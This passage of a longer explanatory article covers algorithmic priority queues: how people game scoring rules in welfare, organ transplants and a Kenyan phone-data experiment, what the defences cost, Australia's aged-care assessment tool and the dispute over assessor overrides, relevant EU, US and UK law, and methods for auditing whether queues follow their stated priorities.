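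He then asked whether gaming had sent livers to the wrong people. If it had, patients receiving transplants in the competitive areas should have become sicker after the reform, as livers went back to those who needed them most. He found no evidence that they had. Each centre seems to have used intensive care to push its own sickest patients forward, so the centres' efforts largely cancelled out, much as in the example in which everyone inflates their answers. The patients still had unnecessary stays in intensive care, and presumably took up beds that others could have used. A scrupulous centre in a competitive area would also have put its patients at a disadvantage, which an average across centres could hide.

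Heart allocation followed a similar course at first. Snyder describes a study showing that before a 1999 reform, patients in areas with more transplant centres were more likely to be in the most urgent category when they received a heart. The reform made that category harder to enter, and the link disappeared. But Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite research from 2018 in which overtreatment of heart patients again rose with the number of competing centres. Because the studies used different measures, they can't prove that doctors found a new way to move patients up the queue, but that is a natural reading.

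### Paying people to fool a phone app

Researchers had to infer gaming from records in Colombia and in the transplant system, but Björkegren and his co-authors set out to cause it. Working with a research centre in Nairobi, they installed an app on 1,557 Kenyans' phones that recorded patterns of use, such as the number of calls and texts. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to score borrowers.

For some weeks the researchers paid participants just for taking part, to learn how each person normally used their phone. Then they offered randomly chosen rewards for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. Outgoing texts were easy to change, calls were harder, and complicated patterns such as the variability of call lengths were harder than simple averages.

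In their model, a person shifts a behaviour by the weight the rule gives it, divided by a measure of how hard the behaviour is to change. Doubling a weight doubles the shift and quadruples the resulting change in the score. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, so a standard rule rewarded both. That rule would lead a typical participant to make about one more call a week but send 11 fewer texts, according to estimates in the 2020 version. The researchers' alternative rule accounted for these responses from the start and put much less weight on texts.

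In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some learned only the goal, while others saw the exact rule and had a calculator to work out their payment. According to the 2025 version of the paper, disclosing the standard rule made its predictions 23% worse, while disclosing the rule designed to withstand gaming made its predictions only 9.3% worse. The margin of error is wide, roughly plus or minus 8 percentage points for the 9.3% figure.

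Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, so the rule predicted income poorly even before anyone tried to fool it. The stakes were also only about $3 a week, and people might try much harder for a home or an operation. But the researchers had told participants in advance how to change each behaviour, which a public service wouldn't do. Payments depended on each person's own score instead of their rank, so nobody's success pushed anyone else down.

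In the experiment, people at the 90th percentile of ability to game the algorithm found it 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. People who rated their technical skills highly found it only about 10% easier than others did, so most of the difference came from traits the researchers hadn't measured. A service would therefore struggle to correct for it.

### Doctors' forms, homelessness interviews and reported posts

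Researchers could measure gaming in Colombia and in the transplant system because the rules, or what people knew about them, changed on a known date. Many queues allow no such comparison. Online requests to English family doctors tripled in two years, but easier access could explain the rise even if no patient exaggerated. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review in which younger, richer and better-educated patients used online consultations more. These patients can probably learn most easily which answers on a form move them up a queue, so there is reason to worry that they would gain most from gaming, but their greater use of online consultations is not evidence that gaming happens.

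Some software may make it less useful to know the right words. Alamoudi and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises "feeling pressure in chest" as a sign of angina, heart pain that a patient might not be able to name. If such a system works, patients who describe their symptoms in plain language will need an adviser less.

Interviews for homelessness services leave a lot of room for coaching because answers about drug use, violence and health are hard to check. Accounts from caseworkers who prepare clients for the interview can't show how common the practice is or how far it moves people up the queue. A rising score isn't proof of coaching either, since scores on the VI-SPDAT questionnaire were unstable even without it. Coaching may even make the score more accurate for someone who distrusts the interviewer and holds back.

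*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a survey of 110 volunteer moderators of more than 400 communities on the discussion site Reddit. Posts enter a shared queue when users report them or automatic filters catch them. Some moderators work down the list, while others start with posts that people have reported or that look most severe or urgent. Mass reporting can get a post into the queue in any of these communities, but it gains much more where moderators start with human reports. The older version of the site shows the number of reports beside each item, which a moderator may take as a sign of urgency. Moderators can also tell the system to ignore future reports on an item, so mass reporting may work only once. The survey relies on moderators' accounts of their own habits and doesn't measure how often mass reporting occurs or succeeds.

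Meta has at least acknowledged the problem, which is one reason its cross-check programme covers human rights defenders.

### Keeping the rule secret

Keeping the rule secret is the easiest defence, and the evidence shows it works to some extent. In Kenya, people who knew only that they should act like a high earner tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these estimates are noisy. In Colombia, scores clustered below the cutoff of 47 only after officials had the formula.

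Colombia gave the formula to officials, and it soon became well known among them, while most families had no easy way to check their own scores. Partial secrecy of this kind gives insiders an advantage. For its second survey, from 2003, Colombia changed the questions and kept the formula secret, but Camacho and Conover note that other researchers still found individuals manipulating the new survey.

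Secrecy also makes it harder for people to argue their own case. If living alone raises a person's score and the service doesn't tell anyone, a widow may never mention that she lives alone, while a man with an adviser will. She also can't tell when a wrong answer entered by a clerk matters. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, so complete secrecy may be unlawful.

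An operator can't easily test how much accuracy it would lose by making its rule public, because if it tells a few users, the rule will leak to the rest. Björkegren and colleagues suggest estimating the loss in advance from how hard each input is to change. In the 2020 version of their paper, they predicted that making the rule public would make decisions at most 4% less accurate across their three outcomes. In the experiment, they measured a loss of at most 8%, so the prediction was too optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

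A service can also publish what counts without publishing the exact weights, as Meta does for its review queue. Honest people then know which facts to mention, but they still can't judge whether the weights are fair, which is often what the dispute is about. The checks are probably better kept secret than the priorities, since an applicant can make an honest claim without knowing which cases staff will verify.

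### What the other defences cost honest people

A service that expects inflated scores can raise its cut-off. For example, a service that helps everyone who scores 50 or more might raise the cut-off to 60 because applicants can inflate their scores by 10 points. An honest applicant who scores 55 must then exaggerate or go without help. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to be accepted the "social burden". If 100 deserving people have scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, and adding 10 points requires a £100 adviser, 20 of them now need an adviser. The social burden is therefore £20 per deserving person.

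Verification burdens everyone who has to produce documents, and homeless applicants often have none. It also takes staff time. If the clinician in the earlier queueing example spent one extra minute checking each case, she would be busy 99% of the time instead of 90%, and the average wait would rise from 90 minutes to about 18 hours. Checking a random tenth of cases would raise it only to about 101 minutes.

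Checks also have to cover the people who handle the data. Colombian families had to show identity cards or birth certificates, and interviewers could see their homes, but these checks didn't stop people from changing the answers afterwards. Björkegren and colleagues cite research showing that when officials may be corrupt, adding indicators of poverty can make targeting worse, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

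Replacing an input that is easy to fake worked well for liver transplants. The new rule relied on clinical indicators of sickness, and after the change the average patient was, if anything, sicker at the time of transplant. But an input that is hard to fake isn't always a good measure of need. Nobody can game Allegheny County's housing model in an interview, but it misses need that official records don't show. In Kenya, though, the rule that withstood gaming was only about 1% less accurate than the standard one when nobody was gaming.

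A rule designed to withstand gaming can be much less accurate than a standard rule when nobody games it. Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation, chosen to show how standard methods can fail, in which the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to change. The gaming-resistant rule's error was about 34 times larger than the standard rule's when nobody gamed, but about 2,000 times smaller when people did, so an operator needs some idea of how much gaming to expect. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The respondents overestimated how easily people would change their behaviour, but judged well which behaviours were easier to change. A service could ask its own caseworkers to make similar predictions.

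Companies commonly retrain a model each time people learn to fool it. In the same simulation, the standard rule's squared error was 3,961 when people first gamed it. The error fell to 626 after one round of retraining and to about 8 after two, but after 1,000 rounds it was still slightly above that of the gaming-resistant rule. If the operator retrained only on the latest data, the rule swung back and forth and never settled. Each swing also changes the place of honest people, even though nothing about them has changed. The first retraining cut the weight on the most informative behaviour from about 3 to 0.06, so people whose high scores had been genuine lost almost all credit for them.

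Penalties make gaming less worthwhile. On the list of 1,000 people, inflating answers saves five days, while being sent from the middle to the back adds 50. If someone in the middle cares only about the wait, a chance of about one in eleven of getting caught is enough to deter him, so randomly checking a tenth of cases would be just enough if the checks were always right. But real checks make mistakes, and they can accuse more honest people than gamers. If 50 of the 1,000 people game, and a check would flag 80% of them and 5% of everyone else, checking everybody would lead to accusations against 40 gamers and about 48 honest people. Fear of a false accusation may also keep people from applying, or from mentioning a problem they can't prove.

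Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer propose setting aside a small share of organs for lower-risk patients, so that their doctors have less reason to game the queue to move them up (Kellogg Insight, *When People Game the System, It Helps to Shake It Up*, 2025).

Reserving some organs for less sick patients can help both them and the very sick. Suppose there are 50 organs for 100 very sick patients and 50 less sick ones. Doctors can move a less sick patient into the top category through an unnecessary stay in intensive care, which is as bad for the patient as losing 10 percentage points of the chance of an organ. If only the top category gets organs, doctors upgrade all the less sick patients, and each of the 150 patients has a 33% chance. If the planner instead reserves 14 organs for the lower category, patients who stay there have a 28% chance. Moving up would give one of them about a 36% chance,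 worth 26% after the stay in intensive care, so nobody moves. The very sick then have a 36% chance instead of 33%. The less sick are also better off, because their 33% chance was worth only 23% after intensive care.

In the economists' model, a planner can always find a share of organs to reserve that leaves the sickest better off than strict priority does. The share can be smaller when large centres each treat many patients. Schummer calls this theoretical result a proof of concept. To choose the share, the planner has to know how much doctors and patients dislike the extra treatment. If nobody was already gaming, reserving 14 organs would cut the number going to the very sick from 50 to 36. Snyder found that rival centres' gaming mostly cancelled out, which suggests that, for livers, the main gain would have been fewer needless stays in intensive care, with little change in who received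 a transplant.

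## Who may change the order, and who answers for it?

One way to stop staff from inflating their clients' scores is to take away their power over the result. Australia did this on 1 November 2025, when its Integrated Assessment Tool began to determine how much home care the government will fund for each older person and how soon the money arrives. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers. One algorithm turns them into a funding level and another into a priority category, and the assessor cannot change either result.

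Australia's national audit office (ANAO) calls the funding algorithm rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*, and anyone could work out the priority category by hand from a short list of points. Many people wouldn't call such a system AI, but the dispute over who may correct it and who answers for its mistakes would be much the same if a trained model did the job. The funding algorithm is also closer to a trained model than the term "rules-based" suggests. In emails that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information, an official explained that the algorithm's third layer consists of regression equations, whose weights come from past data, and that the published rules leave them out.

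### Five points for "urgent"

In *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, the Inspector-General of Aged Care lists the points that decide a person's priority.

| Circumstance | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Urgently needs ongoing support at home | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
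| Has waited over six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

A woman in Sydney who has dementia, lives alone and urgently needs help gets four points. Unless she is Indigenous or at risk of losing her home, nothing else on the list can apply to her, so she can't reach the five points that make a case urgent, no matter how ill she becomes. The government made one exception in June 2026, when it gave everyone with motor neurone disease five points.

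Waits differ greatly by category, according to figures that Aged Care Decisions, a commercial advice service, quotes from the government's My Aged Care website.

| Category | Points | Estimated wait for funding, 30 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | 5 or more | within 1 month |
| High | 4 | 1 month |
| Medium | 2 or 3 | 5 to 6 months |
| Standard | 0 or 1 | 7 to 8 months |

These waits start when the department approves a person for care. The median time from first application was 297 days for people who began ongoing home support between April and June 2026, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Act 2024 Wait Times Report* (2026). That figure also includes the wait for an assessment and the time people took to find a provider, so it doesn't contradict the estimates.

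At the end of 2025, 129 of the 131,366 people on the list were in the urgent category, about one in a thousand. In the first quarter of 2026, urgent cases received 1% of the places released and high-priority cases 4.4%. Nearly everyone else was competing within two large categories, where the date of approval sets the order, so the points have very little effect on ranking. The Inspector-General argues that narrow criteria also suit the government, because it has promised urgent cases care within a month and can take longer over the rest. She accepts that funds are finite, though, and widening the urgent category without adding places would make urgent people wait longer.

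A person can be given a high level of funding but a low priority for receiving it. In SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated*, Lynne Meehan describes the case of her father, John Wilson, who was 91 and had been ill with sepsis. The tool gave him the second-highest level of support, worth $58,000 a year, but a low priority, with an expected wait of ten months. His family spent $2,000 of their own money on a ramp and a fall monitor. He died in late April 2026, and the funding came through three weeks later.

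### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool during its trials. In the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove that power, according to officials' testimony to a Senate hearing, which The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported in April 2026. Assessment organisations learned the details late. The department's internal papers include talking points for calls to them on the eve of the launch, when it also issued a new edition of the assessment manual. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but they had to accept the level it set for ongoing home support.

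The override button stayed in the software, and the system prompts any assessor who presses it for a reason. The department planned to monitor the button's use and raise improper overrides with the assessor's employer as part of managing the contract, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

The instruction is clearer than its legal basis. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), a senator on the committee that examines such rules, objected that the rule the department cites doesn't mention overriding. The department reasoned that the rule prescribes which level follows from which assessment, so nobody has the power to approve a different level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, later agreed that the law doesn't give assessors that power.

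Legally, a person still makes each decision. An official called the assessment delegate approves the result. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson of the department replied, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm." She said the delegate's role was to check that the tool contains an accurate picture of the person. The delegate therefore answers for the inputs, and the government, which wrote the rules, answers for their effects. But the applicant receives the decision from the delegate, who can't explain or change the formula.

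Assessors can also write free-text notes, which help them draw up a support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If a man can wash himself but forgets that the hot tap is running, the note may be the only record of this. The Inspector-General objects that the funding algorithm gives priority to physical abilities, so it can treat someone with serious dementia as independent.

The data behind the funding algorithm give some support to this worry. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review them. Assessors had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The consultants' brief was also limited to whether the data could support a system that worked alongside human decisions, not one that replaced them. The department has since cited the 22,000 assessments as a reason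 to trust an algorithm that does replace human decisions.

### 989 requests for review

An applicant who disagrees with the funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. SBS News reports that 989 people had asked for a review by March 2026, compared with 178 in all of 2024–25. If all 989 requests came after the launch, that is about 13 times the earlier monthly rate. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, puts the 2024–25 figure at 170, which barely changes the comparison.

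By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It had confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 cases unexplained. The department changed or set aside the decision in 22% of the requests it finalised, or 59% of those in which it is known to have confirmed, changed or set aside a decision.

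Health Minister Mark Butler called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small". That is true compared with the more than 200,000 assessments Australia completed in 2024–25, but the comparison counts everyone who didn't ask for a review as correctly assessed. Many may not have known they could ask, and SBS News reports that a reply typically takes 90 days. The 59% doesn't measure the tool's error rate either, because people with the strongest complaints are the most likely to persist.

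A reviewer can correct a box that an assessor ticked wrongly, but probably can't correct a poor result when every box is right, because the reviewer presumably has to apply the same formula. The changes that began on 29 June 2026 let people return an assessment that contains a clear input error, so they have the same limit.

### Consistency as a defence

Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the senators that the old system had given people with similar needs very different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors put 20–25% of people on the highest of the old funding levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. People had also built up $4 billion in unspent funding.

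The regional gap is the best evidence for the department's case, because populations probably don't differ by that much. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may have had more funding than they needed or may have been unable to find anyone to provide the care. Both facts concern how much people received, and Pugh offered no comparable evidence that assessors had been placing people wrongly in the queue.

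Treating similar people alike is a benefit, particularly for applicants who can't argue their case. But the treatment can be consistently wrong, as when an algorithm underrates dementia in every state. Assessors also keep some discretion after the override is removed, because they still choose the answers. One who thinks the result is wrong can enter a lower score for mobility, which, unlike an override, leaves no record of the change or the reason for it. Most of the manipulation in Colombia worked this way.

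### The Ombudsman, the Senate and a route for exceptions

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026 and published his findings on 26 October. EconoTimes reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information didn't adequately explain how answers turned into results, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. One called for plain explanations, publication of the algorithms and a way to seek review of decisions. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

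The algorithm's opacity was a choice. In the released emails, a department official had written a year earlier that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box model. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the Ombudsman's report, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

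The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation. Neither side has established how often the tool is wrong, since the Ombudsman did not test its clinical results and the department's evidence came from earlier versions. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Because an interested party collected these examples, they can show that errors happen but not how common they are.

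On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill sponsored jointly by the opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. To become law, it must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In late November a Senate committee again recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee's interim report found the scoring had caused severe delays and premature admissions to hospital and residential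 care.

The government prefers a narrower route, which it expects to open in January 2027. Under the plan the minister announced in July, assessment organisations would refer cases the tool had failed to capture to the head of the department, who would make the final decision without having met the applicant. The Inspector-General thought the plan fell well short of an override. Unlike an ordinary override, though, it would let one office see all the exceptions, treat them alike and notice when they share a cause. Its value will depend on how quickly the office decides, since a person who may not live ten months can't wait 90 days for an answer. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

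### Do overrides correct errors?

The bill's supporters assume that assessors can tell when the tool is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) tested a similar assumption in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using data from Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. A technical fault had caused the software to show some staff incorrect risk scores, and nobody had told them which scores were wrong. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

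This is good evidence that staff were using something other than the number on the screen, such as what the caller had said. They resisted some scores that were wrong by the software's own standard, but that doesn't show their decisions were right. Staff may find it harder to notice an error built into the design, such as too little weight on dementia, than a score that clashes with the case in front of them.

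Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. By overruling some scores, staff narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated from 20 percentage points to 9. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things they believed the algorithm handled badly. The results for accuracy were mixed.

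Evidence from American courts is less favorable to discretion. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. When judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while many of the judges who did worse seemed to overreact to striking details.

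Australia's assessors are in some ways well placed to resemble the better judges. They may spend three hours with a person who has complex needs, and their notes contain facts the algorithm never receives. Their advantage is smaller in the 24% of assessments done by phone, where they can't watch the person get out of a chair.

Whether an override helps also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it puts 100 of 1,000 people in the wrong category, and assessors correct 60% of these mistakes but also wrongly change 5% of the correct results. They fix 60 errors and create 45, which leaves 85 instead of 100. If the tool had misplaced only 30 people, the same assessors would fix 18 errors and create about 48, leaving about 60, twice as many as before. The break-even point is an error rate of about 8%. This example treats all errors as equally harmful, which favours the tool if its errors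 are more dangerous than the assessors'. The dispute in Australia therefore depends partly on the tool's error rate, which nobody has measured.

### Do overrides bring back inconsistency and favouritism?

Discretion can favour some people over others even when nobody intends it. Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied Kentucky after the state began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Overrides narrowed a racial gap in Pittsburgh but widened one in Kentucky, so whether they make a system fairer depends on the case.

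People who control their own queue may also choose the order that suits them. Maria Ibanez, Jonathan Clark, Robert Huckman and Bradley Staats (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million readings by radiologists who had an assigned order but could depart from it. The doctors tended to pick scans that looked quick and to group similar ones, and more experienced doctors departed from the order more often. Because the company had assigned scans to doctors at random, the researchers could separate the effect of choosing from the difficulty of the scans. They found that choosing made the doctors slower. Grouping similar scans saved time when it happened by chance, but looking through the list to arrange it took longer than the grouping saved.

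This result concerns productivity and doesn't show whether urgent patients waited longer. A radiologist picking quick scans is also doing something different from an assessor who thinks a frail man can't wait ten months. The result is a reason not to let staff rearrange a whole list as they go, but hardly a reason to stop them correcting single cases. Free choice has another drawback on Reddit, where volunteer moderators start with different parts of the work, so how soon a post gets attention can depend on who is on duty.

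Overrides also delay the people passed over. The department released 79,145 places in the first quarter of 2026, or about 6,100 a week. If assessors moved 10,000 people from standard to high priority, some of those left in the standard category would wait up to 12 days longer. That delay may be fair, but assessors never meet the people who bear it. Overriding the funding level costs the government money instead, which better explains why a treasury would want to prevent it.

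The Senate's bill, as Aged Care Insite describes it, would let assessors step in when the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Overrides that can only raise a person's priority are likely to multiply, as unnecessary stays in intensive care did among competing liver transplant centres. A service could limit this by giving each organisation a fixed number of upgrades a month, in proportion to its caseload, and requiring a written reason for each. Assessors would then have to choose the clients the tool had treated worst. The department could also use the reasons to find where the formula goes wrong. The service would have to raise the limit in areas with unusually many misjudged cases.

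### What a person in a queue can demand

The law in most places says more about how a decision is made than about who should go first.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients, set priorities for dispatching ambulances, police and firefighters, or help public authorities judge who qualifies for essential benefits and services. Staff who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. Patients will be able to demand an explanation of its role in a decision that significantly harms their health or rights. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Until then, patients whom software places too low must rely on other laws. A points list like Australia's might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules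 written by people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, people can demand human review, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

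In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. The same reasoning could apply to a patient ranking that staff follow without looking into individual cases, even if the operator argues that its software only produces a score and staff decide. It is less clear whether a place in a queue counts as a significant effect. Ten months without home care probably does, unlike ten extra minutes in a waiting room. In February 2025, the court also held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

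The Digital Services Act dictates part of the order in which online platforms in the EU handle reports of illegal content. National regulators can recognise expert organisations, such as a child-protection hotline, as trusted flaggers, and platforms must give their reports priority. A flagger has to be independent of the platforms and can lose its status if it sends too many inaccurate reports. This favours accuracy over volume, which makes mass reporting less useful. Ordinary users can't demand priority, but they are entitled to a decision on their reports of illegal content, reasons if the platform removes their own post, and a response to their complaints that isn't decided by software alone.

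**American emergency patients** have a right to be examined, whether a person or a computer ranked them. Under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986, any hospital that takes part in Medicare and has an emergency department must give anyone who arrives there and asks for help an appropriate medical screening examination, and triage alone doesn't count as one. The law sets no maximum wait, but in 1995 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a hospital in Puerto Rico where a woman with chest pains waited about two hours with a numbered ticket, then left and died the same day. The court held that failing to attend to someone with such obvious danger signs can amount to refusing the examination. A hospital would have a hard time defending the same wait on the grounds that a computer had set the order.

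**In the United Kingdom**, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the equivalent of Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances, though the limits remain tighter for health data. People can still demand to know about such a decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Applicants for council housing in England have stronger rights under the Housing Act 1996, whether or not the council uses software. They can ask whether they are likely to have priority, how long a suitable home is likely to take and which facts the council has relied on, and they can request a review if those facts are wrong.

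## How can anyone check that the queue follows its stated priorities?

An applicant for council housing in England can ask which facts the council relied on, but his file can't show whether people with less need went ahead of him. Finding that out requires an audit that compares many cases. The audit described here has eight steps. Some need only a spreadsheet of times, while others require the operator to change whom it serves.

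Suppose an emergency department promises to see the most urgent patients first, but a woman with a failing heart waits four hours while a man with a rash sees a doctor within an hour. The rule may depart from the policy, for instance by giving extra points to quick cases. The score may be wrong, perhaps because the software took her breathlessness for anxiety. Or the staff may not have followed the order. The hospital can't tell from her wait alone whether it needs to rewrite the rule, fix the model or talk to its staff. Liu and colleagues draw a related distinction between a prediction, the decision staff make after seeing it and what then happens to the person, and they want services to evaluate all three.

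### Step 1: Turn the priorities into claims that could be false

Australia's promise of funding within a month for urgent home-care cases is easy to check against dates. Meta's stated priorities are harder to check, because almost any order fits them if the current weights on severity, virality and likelihood of violation are unknown. An auditor can still examine pairs of posts in which one ranks higher on all three factors, since that post should go first whatever the weights are. If the factors vary independently, about one pair in four can be checked this way.

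Even this test depends on how virality is defined. The formula that Meta's researchers published in 2022 should pass if virality means how fast a post is spreading now. It can fail if virality means how many views are still to come, because its last step picks the post whose value is changing fastest.

Legal duties can be just as vague. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers and to decide on them "without undue delay" (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). A testable version might require the median trusted notice to get a decision sooner than the median ordinary notice about the same kind of content, and 95% of trusted notices to get one within 48 hours.

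A precise claim can still describe a poor policy, and operators have an incentive to choose claims that their systems will meet. According to BDO's audit of the social network X, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X's management is responsible for interpreting the company's duties under the act and developing benchmarks where needed.

### Step 2: Get the logs, including the people who gave up

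An auditor needs a record of each case's arrival time, the facts the system received, the score and category, the model version, and the cut-offs in force. The record should also show every later change, who made it, and when someone attended to the case or the person left. Alamoudi and colleagues, in their paper on triage in general practice, recommend version control and audit logs because a tool's performance can decline as patients and their language change. Later corrections must not overwrite the facts the system had at the time. If a nurse corrects a pulse reading an hour after the software scored the case, and only the corrected reading is kept, the original placement will look like the model's mistake.

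Wait-time data can easily omit people who left before being seen. If six urgent patients see a doctor after 30 minutes and four give up after three hours, the average wait among those seen is 30 minutes. Including the other four, with waits of at least three hours, raises the average to at least 90 minutes.

An audit also has to count the time people wait before they are ranked. Australia's home-care priority system ranks people only after an assessment, and ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. An audit that began at approval would leave out that wait.

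Logs omit people who never applied and people whom a gating rule turned away before the system opened a file. They also record what someone typed, which may be false.

### Step 3: Count the inversions

An inversion is a pair of cases waiting at the same time in which staff serve the lower-priority case first. Counting inversions requires only each case's category, its arrival time and the time someone attended to it.

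*Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with six patients. A, B, C, D, E and F arrive in that order, with triage levels 3, 4, 3, 4, 2 and 2. When a bed comes free, the rule (most urgent level first, then earliest arrival) gives it to E. If staff choose C instead, C passes E and F, who have more urgent levels, and A, who has the same level but arrived earlier. The inversion rate is the share of patient pairs taken out of order. Six patients make 15 pairs, so if staff follow the rule from then on, the rate is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%.

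Researchers checked how often staff passed over waiting patients in 314,763 visits to two American emergency departments between July 2017 and February 2020, using triage levels from the Emergency Severity Index. Staff passed over 28.8% of patients at least once, and 14.2% in favour of someone in a less urgent level. After adjustment for crowding, staffing and other differences, patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were passed over 11% more often than privately insured patients. Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients were passed over 5% to 6% more often than white or English-speaking patients.

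Some of the jumps probably had good reasons. Level 4 patients made up a fifth of the visits but two-thirds of those who went ahead of someone in a more urgent level, which is what a fast track for simple cases would produce. An auditor should therefore count inversions separately for each stream of patients. The auditor should also add up the minutes of delay, because the basic rate counts a five-minute jump the same as a five-hour one.

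An inversion count shows whether staff followed the order, but not whether the software put patients in the right categories. If the software wrongly puts the woman with the failing heart in level 4 and staff follow the order exactly, the count is still zero.

### Step 4: Compare waits by need and by group

To find cases the system misread, the auditor needs a judgement of need from another source. Clinicians who haven't seen the scores can read a sample of files and rate how urgent each case was on arrival. The auditor then compares how long people with the same rating waited, and what share of them left, across groups.

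Comparing groups' waiting times only within the system's own categories can miss unequal delays for equally urgent patients. Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 truly urgent patients, and the software recognises 90 of those in X and 70 of those in Y. Patients it recognises wait 10 minutes and the rest wait 100. The average urgent patient then waits 19 minutes in X and 37 in Y, even though the two groups wait equally long within each category.

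Differences like this arise with human triage too. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* examined visits for mental and behavioural health problems in a multi-hospital registry. Staff gave about one child in 12 too low a priority, and did so more often when the child was Black or Hispanic or the family preferred Spanish. *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment* (Malmer, Fällman and colleagues, 2025) used registry data on 1.74 million visits to all seven emergency departments in the Stockholm region. Registries make it easy to compare groups, but a difference in waits is hard to interpret without knowing how urgent each patient was.

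Researchers have hardly begun this step for AI triage in family medicine. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues searched for studies that tested such tools on real patients and found four (*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 2026). All four tools followed hand-written rules. The studies reported under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and none compared accuracy between groups, although three had recorded patients' age and sex.

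The definitions in these studies matter as much as the rates. In a Finnish study of 877 patients, the tool's advice exactly matched the nurse's in only 53.7% of cases. The study still rated 97.6% of the advice as safe, because it included advice that was too cautious and some that was not cautious enough. A Dutch study compared an app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of its 4,456 participants. None of the four studies followed patients over time to see who came to harm.

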